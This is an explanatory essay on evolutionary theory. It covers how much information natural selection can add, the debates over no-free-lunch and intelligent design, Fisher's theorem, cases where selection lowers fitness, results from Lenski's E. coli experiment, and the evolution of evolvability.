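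The physicist David MacKay got a far higher figure in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites that are each either good or bad, fitness is the number of good sites, and the less fit half of the offspring die in every generation. Among random genomes, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of √G/2, so removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again. For a genome of 10⁸ sites, the gain is thousands of bits per generation, compared with about one bit without recombination.

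Worden objects that fitness isn't additive in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so their contributions at least multiply. But multiplication alone would not justify his limit, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of individuals, and a product of positive factors ranks them in the same order as the sum of the factors' logarithms. Worden's better point is that the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together, so whether a change helps depends on many other parts.

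Hledík and colleagues explain much of the disagreement. They proved that the gain per generation is at most kNC, where N is now the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones. This limit can be N times higher than the early ones. Kimura and Worden had ignored chance, which amounts to assuming strong selection. Strong selection is inefficient because it uses variation in fitness to speed a gene's route through the population, although only the gene's final success or failure adds lasting information. Weak selection on many genes at once wastes much less. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits, even though selection only slightly changed the odds at each gene.

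For a sexual population of 10,000 with a modest C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

These figures are the same whether or not the source of the information is a judge. They do rule out the careless reading of evolution in which a population improves without any outside information.

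### Does someone have to supply the answer?

Proponents of intelligent design argue that this information must ultimately come from an intelligence. They start from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all search methods do equally well after examining the same number of different candidates, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. With three candidates that each score 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible assignments. Any method that examines two candidates finds a 1 in six of the eight, however it uses the first score to choose the second. Proponents conclude that if evolution does better than blind search, someone must have matched its scores to the problem.

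In 2009, the mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks proposed a measure of this help, which they called active information. If blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p). Their favorite example is a program that Richard Dawkins described in 1986. It starts with random letters, makes imperfect copies, keeps the copy closest to a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, and repeats. With 27 possible characters in each position, a random string has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of matching the line. The program almost always finds it, so the active information is about 133 bits.

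Dembski and Marks are right about this program. Dawkins had typed the target line into the scoring function, which makes that function a judge of value in the full sense, and he acknowledged that evolution has no such distant target. The same measure can be applied to the type that started at 1%. Drift would spread that type through the whole population with probability 0.01, and selection does so almost certainly, so the active information is log₂ 100, the same 6.6 bits as before. Here, active information is just another name for what selection supplies. It comes from a difference in survival, and nobody had to specify in advance which type should win.

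Dembski and Marks reply that the difference in survival itself needs explaining. They proved that if randomly chosen searches succeed with probability p on average, the chance of picking one that succeeds with probability q or more is at most p/q. This follows from the ordinary fact that only a small fraction of the searches can do much better than the average. A good search is therefore as hard to find as the solution it makes easier to find. But the result matters only if nature's processes are like a random pick from all conceivable ones.

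In 2007, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticized the assumption that every assignment of fitness to genotypes should get equal weight. Under that assumption, each genotype's fitness is independent of its neighbors', so changing one DNA letter would be as drastic as replacing the whole genome with random letters, which would almost always be fatal. Yet most human babies are healthy, despite being born with around sixty new mutations. Equal weighting is therefore a strong and false claim about the physical world, though it may look like an admission of ignorance.

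Biologists have studied what selection would do in such a world with Stuart Kauffman's NK model, which lets researchers set how strongly the effect of one site depends on the others. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, compare the model's two extremes for a genome of five million DNA letters. When the sites don't interact, selection changes about 75% of the letters of a random starting genome and reaches the best possible genotype. When every site interacts with every other, neighboring genotypes have unrelated fitness, and the population gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, having changed only one letter in 300,000.

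In this second case, any further change to a letter would be harmful, so a biologist who counted the sites that selection protects, at two bits each, would estimate that the genome contains ten million bits. Yet nearly all of the sequence would still be random. Peck and Waxman use the example to warn against measuring information by counting protected sites, a method that gives at least 49 megabytes for humans. The example also supports Häggström, because it shows how little selection can build when the environment lacks structure.

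The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English added in 2015 that ordinary physics provides this structure. Physical influences mostly weaken with distance in space and time, so most parts of an organism do not strongly affect most others. They also pointed out that Dembski and Marks's average includes processes that ignore fitness. Requiring that organisms reproduce according to their fitness already excludes most of the processes in that average. They imagined a creature with 1,000 DNA letters, which has 3,000 neighbors that differ by one letter, and let it move to the fittest of them. Even when fitness is assigned at random, a single step makes the creature fitter, on average, than more than 99.9% of all genotypes. This result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because a blind search of 3,001 genotypes would do as well, but it means that active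 information can appear without anyone having fitted the landscape to the creature.

One can still ask why physics is so regular. Felsenstein and English noted that if a designer put the information into the laws of physics, evolution needs no further help from it. Such a designer would not be scoring variants, so even in this version of the argument, the process contains no judge.

### Why the data-processing inequality does not forbid adaptation

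Another theorem seems to make adaptation impossible from the start. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Zenil and colleagues use this rule, the data-processing inequality, to argue that processing data cannot create new information about the outside world. A photocopy of a photograph, for instance, cannot show more of the scene than the photograph did. Each generation's genomes are mutated and reshuffled copies of the last generation's, so how could they come to hold more information about the environment?

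Genomes can gain information about the environment because copying is not the only input. Each generation's genomes depend on the previous generation's genomes and on which organisms survived to be copied. The data-processing inequality therefore limits that information to what the founding genomes and the whole record of births and deaths since then contain, and the record grows with every generation. If survival stops depending on genotype, as it nearly does in a mutation-accumulation experiment, new births and deaths add no information about the environment, and the genomes' information about it can only stay the same or shrink.

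Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, concludes that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them. This limit can rise, because an organism's environment includes other organisms that are also evolving.

The inequality also limits information, which is different from ability. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a program that works out good moves gains no information beyond the rules. But it plays far better than someone who has only read the rules. Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that different search procedures can make different parts of the available information usable.

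### Selection of and selection for

A breeder who judges pigeons can say which feature earned a bird its prize. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober asked what the equivalent would be in nature and explained with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes sit above a series of increasingly fine sieves, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. When a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober called this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because their size let them through.

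Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection cannot support this distinction. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If animals with the better pump always have the louder thump, both traits spread together, and the same number of animals survive whichever trait mattered. A breeder could favor one of the two by having it in mind, which nature cannot do. General laws about which traits succeed might provide the distinction instead, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that no such laws exist, because a trait that helps in one setting harms in another. If they are right, singling out one of two linked traits takes a judge. They concluded that natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

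The Price equation supports their first step. Two perfectly correlated traits have the same covariance with fitness, apart from the units, so a record of who reproduced cannot separate them. With several traits, Frank's slopes measure each trait's effect while holding the others constant, but no data can be used to estimate those separate effects if the traits never vary separately.

Sober and other critics, including the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, replied that the distinction depends on causes, not on anyone's intentions. A small ball painted red still falls through, and a large ball painted green does not. Drawing the distinction requires only facts about how this toy works, not a law that small things always succeed.

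Biologists can run the same kind of test on living things, as Novick and Szilard did when their marked bacteria suddenly became rare. The drop in numbers alone could have meant that the marker was harmful, but later bacteria outcompeted earlier ones whichever strain carried the marker. So there was selection *of* unmarked cells, but selection *for* a different mutation that had arisen in one of those cells.

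Knowing the causes doesn't always settle what selection favored. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. The moving speck triggers the tongue and the fly feeds the frog, so we can say that selection favored catching flies or that it favored catching small dark moving things. A designer could settle the matter by saying what the tongue was meant to catch. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that nature has no such designer, but selection works without one, because the frog gets fed whichever description we use.

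### Which requirement the environment meets

One test of whether something represents a standard is whether it can misapply that standard. A pigeon fancier can give the prize to the wrong bird, and a learned reward model can give a wrong answer full marks. A river that drowns the fastest wolf has not made such a mistake, because it represents no standard for wolves. The drowning is unlucky compared with what a biologist would expect of fast wolves.

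Selection also happens without the environment using a fitness score. *Evolvability* (Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas 2024) describes the trouble biologists and philosophers have had choosing a single number for fitness. John Gillespie pointed out that the average number of offspring can be higher for the type that does worse in the long run. Suppose one type leaves exactly one descendant every year, while another alternates between 2 and 0.4. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but it shrinks by 20% every two years and eventually almost disappears. Over longer periods, a measure of fitness also has to include descendants with new traits in new surroundings. Biologists choose the measure and the timescale to suit their question, and their choice doesn't affect which plants and animals survive.

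The environment therefore does not meet the first of the three requirements, a judge of value, but it does meet the second, independent correction. It does not supply the third, an internal evaluator, which by definition is part of the organism or machine. If "evaluator" means anything that sorts, the environment is one, but so are waves that sort pebbles on a beach. Under that definition, the claim that improvement needs an evaluator means only that it needs independent correction, which is what Zenil and colleagues argue and what natural selection exemplifies.

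The first section left open whether Lenski judges his *E. coli* by choosing their sugar and their timetable. These choices affect which mutations are useful, but he doesn't evaluate the bacteria. The daily transfer samples the cells without regard to type, and the better-adapted bacteria are more common in that sample only because they have already multiplied faster. If Lenski inspected the flasks and kept the colonies he liked, he would be a judge, and the population would be under artificial selection.

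A natural environment can include evaluators, such as a female bird comparing mates. Organisms also change their surroundings. A beaver's dam alters the conditions in which its offspring live, so selection is not wholly independent of the beavers. They can influence which traits will be useful, but they cannot bring back a lineage that has died out.

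## What does natural selection improve, and what does it make worse?

Natural selection has no judge. It favors fitter types, meaning only those that leave more descendants than their rivals in a particular environment. Fast wolves replace slow ones, and Lenski's bacteria became about 70% fitter than their ancestor. Such changes often seem to make organisms better, but selection can also spread a trait that leaves the whole population with fewer offspring, and organisms under selection can lose abilities that took their ancestors millions of years to evolve.

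### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930, the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fisher's clearest version, according to Gardner's *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), is that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of genes they can pass on. A variance is never negative, so the theorem appears to prove steady improvement.

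The Price equation shows how selection can raise average fitness. If the trait z is relative fitness, its covariance with fitness is the variance of fitness, and selection passes on the heritable part of that variance. The equation's other term, which covers differences between parents and offspring, can still lower the average. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

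For decades, many biologists took the theorem to describe the whole change in a population's fitness. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that this reading is absurd if fitness also means population growth. Sharks and ginkgoes already existed in the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago, and nobody thinks their populations grew far more slowly then.

Kokko resolves the paradox with an example. A habitat has room for two million individuals, and half of them belong to a new type that leaves 1.7 times as many descendants as the old one. After one round of competition there are 1,259,260 of the new type and 740,740 of the old, but still two million in total. The new type is fitter than the old, but once the old type has disappeared, members of the new type compete only with each other. Each then merely replaces itself, as each member of the old type did before the new one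 arose.

Fisher called this kind of loss the deterioration of the environment, and he counted the other members of the population as part of the environment. The total change in average fitness is

(new population in old environment − old population in old environment) + (new population in new environment − new population in old environment).

Fisher's theorem covers only the first bracket. The second is usually negative, and Fisher expected the sum of the two to stay close to zero, according to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011). *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) proves that the two brackets cancel exactly for relative fitness, whose average is always 1.

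George Price, who worked out what Fisher had meant, was disappointed that the theorem "does not say more". *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports that most mathematical population geneticists agree with him. They accept that the theorem is true but have yet to see its biological significance. Gardner replies that the partial result is the useful one, because it identifies which individuals will have the most descendants and therefore which way the population will evolve. That is a good defense of the theorem, but it doesn't show that the population ends up better off.

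### How selection can lower average fitness

Suppose each individual in a large population would have 5 offspring on its own. A cooperator has one fewer so that a randomly chosen partner can have 3 more. A defector accepts help but gives none. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, everyone receives 3*p* extra offspring on average. Cooperators therefore have 4 + 3*p* offspring, defectors have 5 + 3*p*, and the population's average is 5 + 2*p*.

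| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's offspring | Defector's offspring | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Nearly 0% | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Defectors always have one more offspring than cooperators, so they take over, and the average number of offspring falls from 7 to 5. If cooperators start at 99% of the population, they fall to 1% after about 55 generations.

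Fisher's theorem holds throughout this decline. When half the population cooperates, one generation of selection reduces the cooperators' share to 45.8%. If everyone still received as much help as before, average fitness would rise by 0.04, as the theorem predicts, because fewer individuals now bear the cost of helping. But individuals also receive less help, which lowers average fitness by 0.125, so average fitness falls by about 0.08 overall.

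This result depends on partners meeting at random. If partners are relatives, cooperators receive more help than others do, because their partners are more likely to cooperate too. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping if the benefit times the relatedness exceeds the cost. Here the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, so relatedness must be above one third. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so they would evolve to cooperate, and the average would rise to 7.

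Trees compete in a similar way. Each tree gains by growing taller than its neighbors, but a tall forest receives no more sunlight than a low mat of plants would, and it spends much of its energy on wood instead of seeds. Plant breeders have raised crop yields by choosing shorter plants, which natural selection would have disfavored. Male elk fight over females with large antlers, but if all males had smaller antlers, there would be just as many females to mate with. Kokko notes that the overall effect of such contests is still uncertain. They can harm females but also remove harmful mutations, because males who carry them father fewer young.

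A population can become less fit than its ancestors through a series of advantageous mutations. Lenski describes an experiment in which Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams found this pattern in yeast. Each new type outcompeted the one it replaced, but later types could lose to much earlier ones, as in rock, paper, scissors.

### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Selection can also favor a gene that harms the animals carrying it. In most animals, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a given sperm or egg. A segregation distorter is a gene, or a group of linked genes, that gets into more than half of the parent's sperm or eggs.

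The *t* haplotype in house mice is a well-known example. Some of its genes make products that impair all of a male's sperm, while another protects the sperm that carry the haplotype. A male with one copy often passes it to 90% or more of his young. Two copies usually kill the embryo or make males sterile.

Such a gene can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by 30%. Suppose males with one copy pass it to 95% of their offspring and females to the usual half. If it does no harm, a rare distorter multiplies by 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 per generation. With the 30% reduction, it multiplies by 1.45 × 0.7 = 1.015, so it still becomes more common. The rest of the genome would do better without it, which is why mutations elsewhere that suppress distorters can spread too.

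At worst, selection within a population drives it extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. W. D. Hamilton calculated in 1967 that a Y chromosome that prevented sperm carrying an X from fertilizing eggs would spread until there were too few females left. The cooperation example also ends in extinction if only one offspring in six survives to breed. The population then needs an average of 6 offspring per member to maintain its numbers, so it shrinks once fewer than half its members cooperate, and defectors continue to outreproduce cooperators until the population dies out.

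When a population shrinks, the survivors often benefit from having more food and space. Evolutionary suicide therefore requires damage that continues as numbers fall. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed evolutionary suicide in 2003 in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather to form spores. They mixed cooperative bacteria with cheating strains, which form few spores on their own but more than their share among cooperators. Over repeated rounds of starvation, some of the cheaters became so common that the whole population died out.

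### What Lenski's bacteria gained

Sustained improvement is easier to detect when the surroundings hardly change, as in Lenski's flasks. Six of his twelve populations descend from a strain of *E. coli* that cannot use the sugar arabinose, and six from a nearly identical strain that can. The first strain forms red colonies on a special plate, and the second forms white ones. Researchers can therefore mix an evolved population with a rival of the other color and count both before and after they compete. They also freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them to compete against their descendants.

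Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates in the mixture. A value of 1.7 means that the evolved bacteria double 17 times while the ancestor doubles 10 times. All the populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves that might describe this slowdown, where *t* is the number of generations:

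- with a ceiling: fitness = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4,431)
- without a ceiling: fitness = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

The first curve levels off at about 1.70. The second, a power law, keeps rising by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

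The power law fitted the first 50,000 generations better than the curve with a ceiling. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions among bacteria from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved. This is strong evidence against a ceiling near 1.70, but it doesn't rule out a much higher one.

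The experiment has since moved to Texas and back to Michigan. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that it restarted at 82,000 generations in September 2025 and reached 82,500 that November. At nearly seven generations a day, it should have reached about 85,000 by early December 2026.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalyzed the competitions, comparing the bacteria's advantage per daily cycle with their advantage per generation of the ancestor. Both measures showed the same long-term rise, but they gave different rankings of the twelve populations at almost every point in time and a different fittest population overall. Kokko points out that the evolved populations, though fitter, produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

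### What the bacteria lost

One of the twelve populations gained the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the beginning. But abilities that the bacteria did not need tended to decay. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2019), Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues tested bacteria from all twelve populations against 15 antibiotics that they had never been exposed to in the experiment. In 360 comparisons with the ancestor, the evolved bacteria were clearly more vulnerable in 180 and clearly more resistant in only 18. Most of the decline in resistance came in the first 2,000 generations, when fitness was also rising fastest.

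Such losses can happen in two ways. A mutation that helps bacteria grow on glucose may weaken another ability as a side effect. Mutations can also build up in a gene that the bacteria no longer use, because damage to it does them no harm. Six of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, so they should have lost more if unused genes were decaying. Lamrabet and colleagues found no such difference in antibiotic resistance, which suggests that those losses were side effects.

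By contrast, Leiby and Marx (2014) concluded in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* that the populations lost the ability to use other nutrients mostly through mutations that were harmless in the flasks. An earlier study at 20,000 generations had pointed to side effects here too, as *The problem of mediocre generalists* recounts. Leiby and Marx tested more nutrients at 50,000 generations and found that the populations with high mutation rates had by then lost more of this ability. So in the same experiment, selection weakened some abilities and failed to maintain others.

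One population recently lost the ability to use arabinose, the sugar used to tell the populations apart. Alexa Morton, who was doing the daily transfers in Barrick's lab, noticed red colonies in a population that should have formed only white ones. At 80,000 generations, one colony in about a hundred was red. By 80,500 about half were red, and by 80,767 all of them were. DNA sequencing showed that a mutation had reversed the one-letter change that gave the population's founder this ability. The ability makes no difference in the flasks, so the mutation must have spread because it was in the same cells as a beneficial one. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* bacteria that could not use arabinose, but not selection *for* being unable to use it.

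Parasites have lost far more. The larva of *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives in crabs, swims freely and has limbs like other barnacle larvae. The adult female has no limbs or gut and spreads through the crab as a network of roots that absorb food. Tapeworms also lack a gut, because they absorb what their host has already digested. *Henneguya salminicola*, a tiny relative of jellyfish that infects salmon, has lost its mitochondrial genome and apparently the ability to use oxygen to produce energy. Losing an unused organ can increase fitness, because building it takes energy. The loss is then an improvement if one counts offspring, but not if one counts abilities.

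### Does evolution make progress?

The earliest organisms were simpler than anything alive today, and far simpler than a mammal. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the apparent progress since then could have arisen without any general tendency toward complexity. Life began close to the minimum complexity that an organism can have, so lineages could not become much simpler, and random change could only spread them toward greater complexity. The paleobiologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven one, in which increases are more common than decreases throughout the range of complexity.

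In a simple model, many lineages start at the minimum level of complexity, and at each step each one moves up or down one level with equal probability. A lineage at the minimum stays there when it would have moved down. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 7.5 levels above the minimum, and roughly one in a hundred is at least 26 levels above it. The minimum is still the most common level, much as bacteria are still the most common organisms.

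McShea proposed telling the two kinds of trend apart by looking at lineages well above the minimum complexity, which have as much room to become simpler as to become more complex. He compared the backbones of several mammal groups with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency toward complexity. Other groups do show one, so the evidence doesn't support a single rule for all of life. Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills reported in 2008 that crustacean limbs had become more specialized in many separate lineages.

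Richard Dawkins replied to Gould in 1997 that complexity was the wrong measure of progress. By progress he meant a lineage's tendency to accumulate features that work together to serve its way of life, as the parts of an eye do. He argued that this happens especially in arms races, such as those between predators and prey. When cheetahs get faster, selection favors faster gazelles, and vice versa. Both become better runners even if cheetahs catch no more gazelles than before. *Host–parasite coevolution* recounts that Fisher had also thought evolving rivals were probably a more important source of deterioration than changes in climate.

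Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey observed an arms race in 2002, when they let a bacterium and a virus evolve together for several hundred generations. The bacteria resisted viruses from earlier in the experiment better than those from later on. But Alex Hall and colleagues reported in 2011 that in longer experiments, the steady escalation gave way to fluctuations, with different defenses useful at different times. Dawkins expected arms races to end, for example when one side goes extinct, so they support progress only for a time.

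The physicist Christoph Adami measures complexity differently, by how much information a genome holds about its environment. With Charles Ofria and Travis Collier, he studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete, and argued in 2000 that selection in a fixed environment must increase this information. The argument depends on mutation and drift not destroying information faster than selection adds it. If a lineage moves into a simpler environment, such as the inside of a crab, much of its old information becomes useless and can decay.

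Gould accepted that selection adapts organisms to their local surroundings, so much of what Dawkins and Adami describe is compatible with his view. He disagrees with them mainly over how far local gains accumulate. Lenski's bacteria show that gains can continue for tens of thousands of generations when conditions stay the same. But conditions have changed repeatedly over the history of life, which changed what counted as a gain.

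### Fitness is not well-being

None of these is a measure of how well life goes for the organisms. If each pair of mice in a stable population produces 50 young, on average two replace their parents and 48 die without doing so, many of them from hunger, cold or predators. Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 that he could not believe a benevolent God had deliberately created wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Selection favors those wasps if they leave more descendants. A caterpillar's suffering, if it can suffer, affects selection only if it changes how many descendants some organism leaves. Pain can help an animal avoid injury, but selection does not reduce the pain a gazelle feels while being eaten, once it can no longer escape.

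Evolution therefore shows that competence can arise without an evaluator, but not that good outcomes can. In the sickle-cell example from the first section, selection raises the population's average fitness from 0.90 to 0.91 by spreading the variant, even though some babies in every generation then inherit a severe disease. The fitness calculation includes their illness only as a reduction in the number of children they will have.

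## How could selection improve the ability to evolve?

Natural selection may have shaped the processes that produce new variants. The enzymes that copy and repair DNA affect how often mutations arise, sex reshuffles them, and an embryo's development determines how each one affects the body. If selection has improved these processes, evolution has become better at adapting without anything evaluating adaptability, which would make it much more like a machine that improves its own way of improving. Mutation and recombination rates differ between species and depend partly on their genes, so the ability to evolve can change. Biologists disagree about whether selection has ever favored such a change because of the adaptations it led to.

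### What biologists mean by evolvability

Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, define evolvability as the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, define it as an organism's capacity to generate heritable phenotypic variation, whether or not the variation is useful. A genome that breaks easily could be highly evolvable by the second definition but not the first, because it generates plenty of heritable variation but almost none of it helps. Here, evolvability means the capacity of a population or lineage to generate heritable variation that proves adaptive, which is close to Wagner and Altenberg's definition.

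They also distinguish variation, the differences that exist in a population now, from variability, the population's tendency to produce differences. A colony grown from one bacterium has almost no variation but high variability, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry.

Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability: progress and key questions*, point out that the causes of a population's ability to evolve depend on the timescale. Over a few generations, its response to selection depends on the heritable variation it already has. Over longer periods, the response depends on mutation and on how development works. Over the longest periods, it depends on new forms of inheritance, such as sex.

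Biologists can measure a trait's short-term ability to evolve by dividing its heritable variance by the square of its average. The result is the trait's proportional change per generation when a 1% increase in the trait raises fitness by 1%. Across published estimates, the median is 0.10% for lengths of body parts, so a length would take about 715 generations to double. The median for fertility is 2.28%, so doubling would take about 30 generations. These figures are a poor guide to longer periods. Horseshoe crabs have changed little since the Jurassic, and biologists still don't know whether the crabs lacked the ability to change or selection kept them the same.

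### What a mutation does to the body

In 1959 the computer scientist R. M. Friedberg tried to evolve programs by randomly changing their code and keeping the versions that worked better. Wagner and Altenberg recount that the attempt failed because the changes effectively randomized what the programs did. John Koza succeeded in 1992 by having programs exchange whole branches of their logical structure. Both men used selection, but their results differed because of how changes to the code affected the programs' behavior.

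The counterpart in living things is the genotype-phenotype map, the rules by which changes in inherited instructions become changes in the organism. An important property of this map is modularity, meaning that most genes affect traits that work together and leave other traits alone. In 1995 Georg Halder and colleagues switched on a single fruit-fly gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong parts of the body. Eyes with corneas and light-sensitive cells grew on wings, legs and antennae. The parts of each eye still fit together, even though the eye was in the wrong place.

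A mutation that improves one trait is less likely to do harm elsewhere if development limits how many other traits it alters. As a rough illustration, suppose that it alters ten others, and that each alteration independently has an even chance of doing harm. Only one such mutation in 1,024 would do no harm elsewhere. If development limited the side effects to two traits, one in four would do none. But Pélabon and colleagues note that when genes affect many traits, each trait also has more genes that can vary, so modularity doesn't always make a population more evolvable.

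Some developmental processes also adjust to changes elsewhere in the body. Growing nerve cells send out more branches than the body will keep, and many that reach no suitable target die back. If a mutation lengthens a leg, the nerves can therefore reach its end without further mutations. Kirschner and Gerhart count this exploratory behavior among the properties that let animals evolve different bodies from largely the same basic processes.

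Robustness is the tendency of development to give the same result despite mutations. At first it leaves selection less to act on, but the hidden mutations accumulate, and a change in the environment can expose many of them at once. Whether this helps a population adapt depends on what the mutations do when exposed. Pélabon and colleagues describe bacteria in which hidden variation sped up the evolution of a fluorescent protein. They also describe fruit flies in which extra genetic variation in resistance to drying out did not speed up the response to selection.

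*Biological Evolvability* summarizes the biophysicist Michael Conrad's view that evolvable systems balance a stable phenotype with an exploring genotype. Conrad also saw how added complexity could help a population that is stuck because every available mutation is harmful. If a gene is accidentally duplicated, for instance, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Conrad called this an extradimensional bypass because the added component gives the population a new direction in which to evolve.

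### The foresight problem

Selection depends on which organisms reproduce now, but much of the benefit of a modular body or a spare gene comes later. Draghi and Wagner (2008) describe this as an apparent conflict between selection for evolvability and the short-sightedness of natural selection.

Suppose a gene reduces its carriers' offspring by 1% but would help their descendants adapt to an ice age 10,000 generations away. If carriers start as half the population, non-carriers will outnumber them by about 23,000 to one after 1,000 generations. In all but enormous populations, the gene will have vanished long before the ice age. Without the 1% reduction, the gene would be neutral until then, and its survival would depend on chance. Andreas Wagner (2022) calls selection on the future effects of a mutation "second order" and notes that it is weaker than selection on mutations that change fitness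 directly.

### How a mutator can hitchhike

Second-order selection does not need foresight if a gene stays in the same organisms as the improvements it causes. Take a population of one million asexual bacteria, in which 100 cells are mutators. A mutator is a genotype with a raised mutation rate, often because its DNA repair is broken, and here the rate is a hundred times normal. The 100 mutators produce as many new beneficial mutations as 10,000 ordinary cells would. The other 999,900 cells are ordinary, so the mutators' share of new beneficial mutations is

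10,000 / (10,000 + 999,900) ≈ 1%.

Mutators, which have a broken repair gene, are only 1 in 10,000 of the population but produce about 1 in 100 of its beneficial mutations. If one of those mutations takes over the population, the broken gene takes over with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. The broken gene spreads because of an improvement that has already happened, not because of any that might follow.

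In the other 99% of takeovers, the winning mutation arises in an ordinary cell, whose descendants displace the mutators. But new mutators keep appearing, because many different mutations can break a repair gene. If mutators return to 1 in 10,000 cells before each takeover, the chance that at least one takeover has carried a mutator passes 50% after 69 takeovers. Some optimization programs use the same link by letting each candidate solution carry its own mutation rate.

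Harmful mutations hinder this process. Suppose a new harmful mutation appears in one in 5,000 offspring of ordinary cells and one in 50 offspring of mutators. Over many generations, the mutators then multiply about 2% more slowly than ordinary cells. If one cell in 500,000 becomes a mutator each generation, new mutators offset these losses when mutators make up 1 in 10,000 of the population, the share assumed above. A mutator can still spread if it gains a beneficial mutation that makes it multiply 10% faster, since its net advantage is about 8%, but a 1% gain is too small to make up for the 2% disadvantage.

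Recombination hurts a mutator gene more, because it separates the gene from the improvements it causes. Suppose a beneficial mutation arises in a sexual animal whose mutator gene is on a different chromosome. Each offspring that inherits the improvement has only an even chance of inheriting the mutator gene too. While mutators are rare, almost every mate lacks the gene, so after ten generations only about one in 1,024 copies of the improvement is still with the original mutator gene. An improvement with a 10% advantage takes nearly 300 generations to spread from one copy through a population of a million. Recombination also frees the mutator gene from the harmful mutations it causes, but these are so much more common than beneficial ones that the gene usually loses overall.

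Wagner and Altenberg extend the argument from mutation rates to the genotype-phenotype map. A gene that makes useful mutations elsewhere more likely can spread by hitchhiking with them, without competition between groups. They find that this is effective only without recombination, so it cannot easily explain how animals became modular.

### When selection favors less variation

Modifier genes affect how other genes mutate, recombine or are passed on. In a population that has already adapted, selection usually favors modifier genes that reduce variation.

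A simple asexual case shows why. Suppose that the best type has fitness *w* and that a share *u* of its offspring carry a new harmful mutation. At equilibrium the best type neither spreads nor shrinks, so the population's average fitness must equal *w*(1 − *u*). Now let a modifier gene lower the harmful share to *v*. Relative to the average, best-type organisms with the modifier multiply each generation by

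*w*(1 − *v*) / *w*(1 − *u*) = (1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*).

This is greater than 1 whenever *v* is smaller than *u*. If the modifier lowers the share from 2% to 1%, it gains about 1% per generation. A modifier that raised the mutation rate would decline.

Population geneticists call the general result the reduction principle. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017) proved it for mutation, migration and recombination together, however closely the modifier is linked to the genes it affects. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* explains that in a large, randomly mating population under constant selection, the only unbeatable rates are the lowest possible ones. The principle concerns a modifier's overall effect, so according to Altenberg (2009), in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, a modifier that acts on several genes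 can raise the mutation rate at some of them if it lowers the rate enough at others.

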